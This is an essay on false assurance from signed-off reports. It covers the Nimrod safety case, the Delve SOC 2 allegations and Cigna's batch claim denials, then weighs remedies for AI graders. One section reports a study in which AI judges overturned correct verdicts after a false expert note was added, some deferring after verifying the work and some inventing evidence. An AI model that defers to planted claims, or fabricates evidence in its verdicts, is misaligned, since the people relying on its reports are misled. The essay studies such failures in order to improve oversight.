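BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct ignited the fuel on XV230.

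Other parts of the safety case looked finished but were false. The British military's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, compares several of that case's statements with the facts.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire started | The area had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
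| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The safety case also missed the hazard that a valve could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling, which could then run back along the fuselage and seep in near the duct. Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely source of the fuel that burned. Both the valve and the duct were working as designed, so the fire may have started without any part failing.

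The claim about fire suppression closely resembles a false pass from an AI grader, and the valve resembles an uncovered error. The unclassified hazards resemble criteria that the grader marks CANNOT_ASSESS, which Autorubric's total score does not show by default.

Nimrod crews knew when they used the duct, and mechanics knew how often couplings leaked, so they could have corrected some of these statements from memory. But in another speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

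### A handover nobody had read for

A reader could spot the open hazards without knowing anything about Nimrods, because they were in BAE's reports. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Many of these had only a vague note that further work was needed.

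A careful reading would have exposed the deception, if that is the right word, but the project team didn't read the reports carefully or check the work in any other way. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

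QinetiQ's signature was arguably worse than no signature, because it suggested that someone had checked the work independently. The project team also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

The project team later assessed the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the Review found that the team's safety manager, a civilian with too little experience and hardly any supervision, had assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and then covered up what he had overlooked. Rubber-stamping at the handover was therefore only part of the failure, because the team might have misjudged the fatal hazard even if it had known about every open one in 2004.

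Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is hard to prove, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But British and American accident investigators confirmed the military inquiry's main conclusions about the cause. Two organisations signed off the safety case with 40% of its hazards still open, regardless of what started the fire.

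### Why the signatures came so easily

The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. In the experiments on automation bias, a good record likewise made people check less. The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than it looked, because much of it came from a safer kind of flying. The aircraft had been refuelling in the air with permanent equipment only since about 1989, and the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s.

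Incentives had the same effect. The Review devotes a chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, to pressures inside the Ministry of Defence. The organisation responsible for supporting the Nimrod had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while reorganising repeatedly and supporting two wars. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. In 1998, a review team had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but the warning was dismissed at a meeting at the time as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

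Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project leaders' failures but didn't excuse them. At BAE the motives were different. According to the Review, as quoted in The Independent, the company's chief airworthiness engineer mainly wanted "an impressive-looking set of reports on time" and hoped the project would bring in new business.

It is difficult to say which mattered most. Someone who believes an aircraft is safe sees little harm in signing a report unread, and someone with a budget to cut has a reason to believe that it is safe. BAE's behaviour at the handover went beyond either of these. Haddon-Cave found that it was deliberate, but that is the judgement of an inquiry, not a criminal conviction.

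### Delve's matching reports

Companies that store other firms' data often have to show their customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In it, an independent auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy. A control might be a regular review of which employees can open customer records. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, so the auditor can't properly reach a conclusion until the period ends.

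Delve, a startup that had raised money at a $300 million valuation, sold what it called AI-powered help with SOC 2 and similar certifications. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers alleged in a post called *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company faked these certifications by fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using "certification mills" that approved whatever they received.

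Much of their case came from a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of clients' reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main claims:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors.
- All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.
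- Some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended.
- Reports marked controls as effective although evidence was missing, for example that the company had tested its response to a security incident.

Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc., it attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

That explanation is plausible, because auditors do use standard wording, and a mistake in a template will appear in every report based on it. Whether 259 identical conclusions are suspicious depends on how often honest auditors find serious problems. If they gave a clean opinion in 95% of audits, the chance of 259 in a row would be about two in a million, but at 99.9% it would be 77%. Many companies also fix their problems before the auditor arrives, or postpone the audit until they have, which makes clean opinions more common.

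The allegation about timing is much more serious, because a template can't explain a finding that came before the evidence. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another vendor in the industry, describes the leaked files as drafts, with test results already filled in before clients had sent descriptions of their companies. A draft with "no exceptions noted" on every line could be fraud, or it could be a default that an auditor was supposed to correct later, like the normal findings that software inserts into doctors' notes. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports, and with the dates on which evidence arrived, would show which it was.

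If the allegations are true, buyers could learn nothing about security from the reports, however detailed, because a pass is not evidence of lower risk when everyone passes.

A buyer would have had little chance of noticing the repetition, which shows only when someone compares many reports. A client, however, would have known something was wrong if it had never rehearsed its response to a break-in and its report said the control was effective. But it needed the report to win customers, so it would have had a strong reason not to complain. Corporate Compliance Insights describes procurement departments demanding the document, sales teams rushing to get it and everyone moving on once it arrives.

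According to DeepDelver, the reports were false because of fraud, and few people questioned them because of incentives. Buyers may have been too impressed by an orderly document, but even a sceptical buyer couldn't have discovered much from a single copy. If Delve's account is right, there was no fraud, but the industry's reliance on near-identical documents would still be a weakness.

These March 2026 reports contain an accusation and a denial, but no finding by a court, a regulator or an accounting body. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, who writes about accounting, called the claims specific enough to take seriously but said he hadn't verified them. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced moves to Delve's rivals, and Captain Compliance reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. These reactions show that the accusation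 damaged Delve's reputation, which could have happened even if it were false.

The case still matters for AI grading because the work was divided between software, which helped to prepare a structured report, and a human auditor, who was supposed to confirm it. The customer relied on the auditor's name. Unlike Delve's buyers, an organisation that uses an AI grader usually holds all of the reports, so it can check whether they change when the work changes.

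### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the United States, insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that the insurer Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, had found a way for its doctors to reject such claims without opening the patient's file.

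Cigna's PxDx system uses an algorithm to compare the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag combinations that Cigna doesn't consider acceptable. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) summarises former employees' accounts that doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

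That 1.2-second average probably doesn't mean that a doctor glanced at each claim, since signing a batch of several hundred in a few minutes would produce the same figure. Rucker and colleagues reported that one doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. This would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but even 30 seconds per claim would take 500 hours, about three times a normal working month.

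Cigna rejected the report as "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to answer further questions. It told the trade publication Becker's that it categorically disagreed with "this mischaracterization" of its process.

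Cigna's reply deals mainly with the claims it paid, although the controversy is about the claims it denied. Quick denials do have a reasonable defence. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have little to add. Whether this defence works depends on how often the algorithm flagged a test that the patient needed and the plan should have covered. The 1.2-second figure is evidence of how carefully doctors checked the flagged claims, but careless checking does no harm when the flags are correct, and the figure doesn't show how often they were.

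Appeals would also be a poor guide to the error rate. Former employees said that the system focused on tests costing a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than go to the trouble of appealing. Patients are the most likely to notice a wrong denial, since they know why they had the test, but they see only their own letter. They could not learn from it that the doctor who rejected the claim might never have opened their file.

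Automation bias seems a weak explanation, because former employees said nobody expected the doctors to check. A former official who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that the team thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. The people running the process apparently understood what a signature meant, so an orderly list didn't mislead them. The false assurance would have affected any regulator or patient who assumed that a doctor had reviewed the claim.

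Cigna also measured how fast its doctors worked on other requests. A later investigation by the same two news organisations, republished by the campaign group PNHP, described dashboards from early 2022 with a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor said colleagues had complained that they couldn't review such cases properly in that time. This shows that Cigna had the data to notice a review lasting 1.2 seconds, though not that the same pressure applied to PxDx.

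Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that PxDx violates the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Their complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. The two main bodies that accredit health insurers also opened investigations, and a congressional committee asked Cigna for its legal analyses of the system.

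Unlike the pharmacist in the thyroid example, these doctors approved a machine's rejections. An organisation could check for rubber-stamping of either kind of verdict by logging how long reviewers have the work itself open. A very short time is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but a long time is weaker evidence of care, since people can leave a file open while they do something else.

### Accidents without a denominator

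The Nimrod Review was prompted by an accident, so it can't show how often safety cases are sound, or how often people sign sound ones without reading them. Suppose officials leave a third of all safety cases unread. An investigator looking into three accidents would expect to find an unread safety case in one of them even if reading made no difference. To estimate the danger of leaving safety cases unread, someone would have to compare read and unread ones for similar systems, including systems that never had an accident.

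The evidence on safety cases is much weaker. Habli, in *Safety Cases* (2020), was still asking which research methods could show whether safety cases work, and how those methods would show it. Sujan (2016) reviewed their use in six British industries and noted criticism that they had sometimes made safety management worse by encouraging a "tick-box" approach. Sujan still thought they could help hospitals, as long as hospitals used them to set out risks rather than to show a regulator that the risks were acceptable.

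Haddon-Cave wrote that many military safety cases were long and obscure, and tended to give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them in a shorter form. He may be right, but an inquiry into the loss of one aircraft can't show how much good they do elsewhere.

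The format may also have had little to do with the failures. People believed the Nimrod was safe before anyone wrote the safety case, and QinetiQ can't have been persuaded by the reports, because it hadn't read them. The polished presentation at the handover may have helped reassure the people in the room, but a plain one-page letter from BAE saying the work was complete might have got the same signatures.

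## Tests of ways to restore scrutiny

Each remedy below addresses only one or two of the ways a report can mislead, and most have a measurable drawback. A longer list of hazards would not have saved the Nimrod, because the people who signed the safety case hadn't read the existing list. But reviewers who read carefully may need a better list if the rubric leaves out the error.

### Searching for missing criteria

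People and models are poor at seeing what a rubric lacks just by reading it. They can instead write an answer that passes every criterion and then look for what is wrong with it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this called completeness probing. A model writes an answer intended to satisfy the whole rubric. A separate reviewer model, which sees only the question and the answer, lists what a good answer would still need. Another model call then turns the relevant omissions into new criteria.

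In the thyroid example, a model told to satisfy the twelve criteria might write an answer with no dose in it. The reviewer model would probably notice, and the rubric would gain a line about the usual starting dose. But if the answer included a dose, nothing would be missing and the rubric would still lack that line. In a companion step called negative probing, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric may overlook. This would help if one of them contained a wrong dose and the reviewer model recognised the error.

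When used to rank chatbot answers, Rubricon's rubrics were 9% more consistent with expert-written rubrics than those of the best rival method. This is weak evidence about how much they cover, because the expert rubrics also have gaps. A generated rubric could agree perfectly with one from HealthBench and miss the same dosage errors that it misses.

Rubricon is also designed to rank models, which isn't the same as approving an answer. Tkachenko and colleagues want a rubric to leave out basic criteria that any existing model would pass. When the software borrows criteria from discarded drafts, it ignores those that all eight sample answers passed every time. A criterion on the levothyroxine dose could easily be left out because it doesn't help to choose between two good chatbots, even though it may be the most important one for a pharmacist.

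*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria in a rubric by comparing several attempts at the same task. If one spreadsheet contains live formulas and another contains pasted numbers, and the rubric scores them equally, it may lack a criterion. The paper's test is closer to the problem of false assurance, because a program could check the spreadsheets' cells. Of 312 wrong spreadsheets, a simple rubric written by the same model passed 42.6%, and RubricCraft's passed 29.5%. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the program accepted.

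Part of this gain may come from RubricCraft's rubric writer seeing how the reference solution differed from the original file, which the simple rubric's writer didn't see. Comparing attempts can also go wrong when the attempts share a mistake. AI auditors examined 19 rubric repairs prompted by attempts from three model families, and judged 11 improvements and 4 regressions. In some of the regressions, the repaired rubric accepted an error that all three models had made. Building each rubric took about 14 model calls and 575,000 tokens on average, which is reasonable if the rubric will grade thousands of answers but a lot for grading just one.

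### Added criteria and outside sources

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch the planted medical errors that rubrics missed. In one, they gave the grader an explicit criterion for each of their 13 error types. The grader then caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage (urging someone to seek unnecessary emergency care) and 61.8% of treatment errors.

The criteria described exactly the types of error that the researchers had planted, and nobody has such a list for the errors a chatbot will make in the future. An organisation could still add the 13 types to every medical rubric, since they are based on mistakes that chatbots have made before. The more immediate problem is that the grader often flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.

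The other repair used a program that split each answer into claims, searched outside sources for evidence on each one and flagged those that the results didn't support. Farrow and colleagues ran it on 380 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with a planted error that had the same rubric score. The program picked out the error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It did particularly well on wrong doses and invented evidence, which rubrics usually miss. The test didn't include omissions, which give the program no claim to check.

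However, the program also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims independently, so some of the flags may have been correct.

In the earlier example of 1,000 medical answers, 830 had all-pass reports, and 110 of those contained a serious error. Suppose the program catches 78% of these errors and also raises false alarms on 55.3% of all answers, whether or not they contain a serious error. It would leave 333 answers unflagged, about 11 of them with a serious error, so the risk for an unflagged answer would be about 3%, down from 13%. The reviewer would have to check the other 497 answers, about four-fifths of which would be sound. But each flag points to a particular claim, and a pharmacist can judge a claim such as "5 milligrams a day" in seconds.

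### Letting the grader abstain

A grader that must choose between pass and fail will sometimes guess. Autorubric lets the grader return CANNOT_ASSESS instead, and a reviewer who sees that verdict at least knows which line to check by hand.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared several of the software's settings but didn't isolate the effect of letting the grader abstain. The effect on false passes is probably modest. One of the most common mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was passing a two-part criterion when only half of it was met, and a grader that makes this mistake presumably wouldn't abstain.

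### Grading a sample blind

People can estimate the rate of false passes by judging a sample of the work without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes such a check on software that decided whether new versions of a marketing chatbot were ready for release. Two people and an AI judge separately assessed 60 test cases, 40 that the software had passed and 20 that it had failed.

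The two people agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17 for one and 0.00 for the other. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.36.

The gate was better than those figures suggest, because it had failed 16 of the 20 cases for slow replies and the other 4 for routing or measurement faults, which the people could not see in the text they read. The 40 passes matter more for false assurance. The published agreement figures imply that one person rejected 6 of them and the other rejected 4. The AI judge rejected 9, for problems such as truncated replies and invented product features. By the two people's standards, 10 to 15% of the gate's passes were wrong, though with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%.

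If reviewers read a random sample of n all-pass answers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below roughly 3 ÷ n. That limit is about 3% for a sample of 100 and 1% for a sample of 300.

Blind grading is slow and tedious. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people struggle to apply a complex rubric to long answers without help, and that they change their criteria as they go. Correcting the AI's verdicts is easier, but the reviewer starts from the AI's opinion. If the organisation feeds those corrections back to the grader as examples, the grader will learn to repeat any mistakes the reviewer accepted. The article favours having experts list the facts an answer needs and letting a model find them in the text. This uses experts' time better, but it can't catch errors in facts that nobody listed.

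### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making an initial decision that they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think before accepting the advice.

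| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | (none given) | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it didn't reduce their accuracy overall. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait.

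According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best. But participants' average wish to use the system frequently did not differ significantly between cognitive forcing (3.62 on a five-point scale) and immediate advice (3.78). They did find the forcing designs more complex.

The gain could matter a good deal for the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who catches 60% of errors alone and needs to catch 27% with the report to do as well. If the 60% fell in the same proportion as accuracy did here, the reviewer would catch about 10% with the report shown immediately and 33% with cognitive forcing. Even with cognitive forcing, a reviewer who catches 80% alone would fall well short of the 64% needed. The participants were lay people choosing ingredients, so the direction of the effect is more believable than these numbers.

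Evidence is mixed on whether it helps for people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* summarises a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first, and then had to confirm or change it, usually agreed even when it was wrong. But the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from an AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts made their own estimates first, but the AI still led some of them to abandon a correct one.

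*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and also has them decide first. Participants classify an aircraft, see a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirm or revise their answer. This design can show how often people abandon a correct judgement, but not whether deciding first protects them, because no participants see the advice before deciding.

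A reviewer who decides first reads the answer and records a decision before opening the AI grader's report. This takes about as long as working without the grader. An organisation could require it for a random tenth of answers, which would also supply the blind sample.

### Making reviewers accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites this study as evidence that accountability improves performance. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants.

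*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found by contrast that imposing accountability on professional pilots flying test scenarios made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's extra demand may not have added much.

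Motivation could explain some of the variation between other studies too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Professional reviewers may therefore be more careful than the experiments suggest. But the people who signed for the Nimrod and the doctors who signed Cigna's denials were professionals too.

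What an organisation measures probably matters more than the signature. If it counts only how many reports a reviewer clears in an hour, it makes that person accountable for speed. The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a report takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, making the two equally easy would be a simple improvement.

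### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports directly test whether security screeners are paying attention by using software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener reports each threat and immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software was set to insert an artificial threat into 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who detected more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard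 deviation in detection of artificial threats was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of success in a covert test.

The artificial threats were easier to find than real ones, so the detection rate for them overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Earlier research at an airport found that about a third of such images look unrealistic, and screeners may also recognise pictures they have seen before. Detection of the artificial threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to skill and how much to familiarity. They also had no usable data on false alarms.

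Ranking individual screeners took many tests. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per person, depending on the period.

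An organisation could do the same with AI graders' reports by planting a wrong dose in a sound answer that has twelve passes. If 3% of answers contained errors, a pharmacist reviewing 40 answers a day would take about four months to see 100 errors. Testing a whole team would be quicker. If ten pharmacists together catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the team's catch rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. The break-even calculation needs this rate, and hardly any organisation can know it without such a test.

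The planted answers would have to resemble real mistakes, and the software would have to withdraw them before they could reach a patient. Reviewers might also relax once they have found the planted error, as screeners can when the system tells them that a bag contains no artificial threat. People find rare targets more easily when they see them more often, so planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it, but Buser and colleagues tested only its use as a measure.

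### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI doesn't get tired or rush, and it can run code or open files to check the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reviewer would keep its verdict when told that an expert disagreed. Four AI judges, each able to inspect the finished work, assessed whether other AI agents had completed tasks in software, databases and web research. The researchers then reran the same cases with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

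Judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after reading the false note, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. Judges reversed about a tenth of their correct verdicts even after a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

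On four of the five sets of tasks, the note was more effective at getting judges to reject good work than at getting them to approve bad work, which is mildly reassuring about all-pass reports. On the fifth, a set of software repairs, judges were more easily persuaded to approve bad work.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with one Claude model. When the judge was initially wrong, the note was true and sometimes led the judge to correct its error, so the table shows both effects.

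| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
| Second check on every fail | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction worked best. Brown and colleagues stress that it also removed most of the helpful corrections, but it still helps overall if the judge is usually right. For a judge that is right 90% of the time and is shown a contradictory note in every case, the instruction would preserve 117 correct verdicts and lose 18 corrections per 1,000 cases. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

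A simpler precaution is to withhold the first grader's report until the second AI has recorded its own verdict. This adds almost no time, whereas asking a person to decide first uses up most of the time the grader was meant to save. The two AIs can still make the same mistakes, as different models often do. A second AI is therefore most useful when it has evidence the first lacked, such as a test log or a drug reference, and when people also check its verdicts on a blind sample.

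### Article 14 and awareness of the bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

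The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating students' learning and screening job applicants, so Article 14 would generally apply to an AI grader that marks exams, but usually not to one that a company uses to check its own chatbot. These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

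Knowing that an aid can be wrong hasn't been enough to keep people from being misled by it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and the students in the flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong, but wrong advice still misled both groups. Neither study compared people who had a warning with people who didn't, so the warnings may still have helped somewhat.

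In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment with pairs and individuals, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing what the aid failed to mention). A report that correctly passes twelve items but doesn't mention a wrong dose can lead its reader to make an omission error.

More specific information might work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For the thyroid report, a line above the table could state that no criterion checks the dose. The pharmacist would then know to check it, but someone would have to notice the gap before the line could be written.
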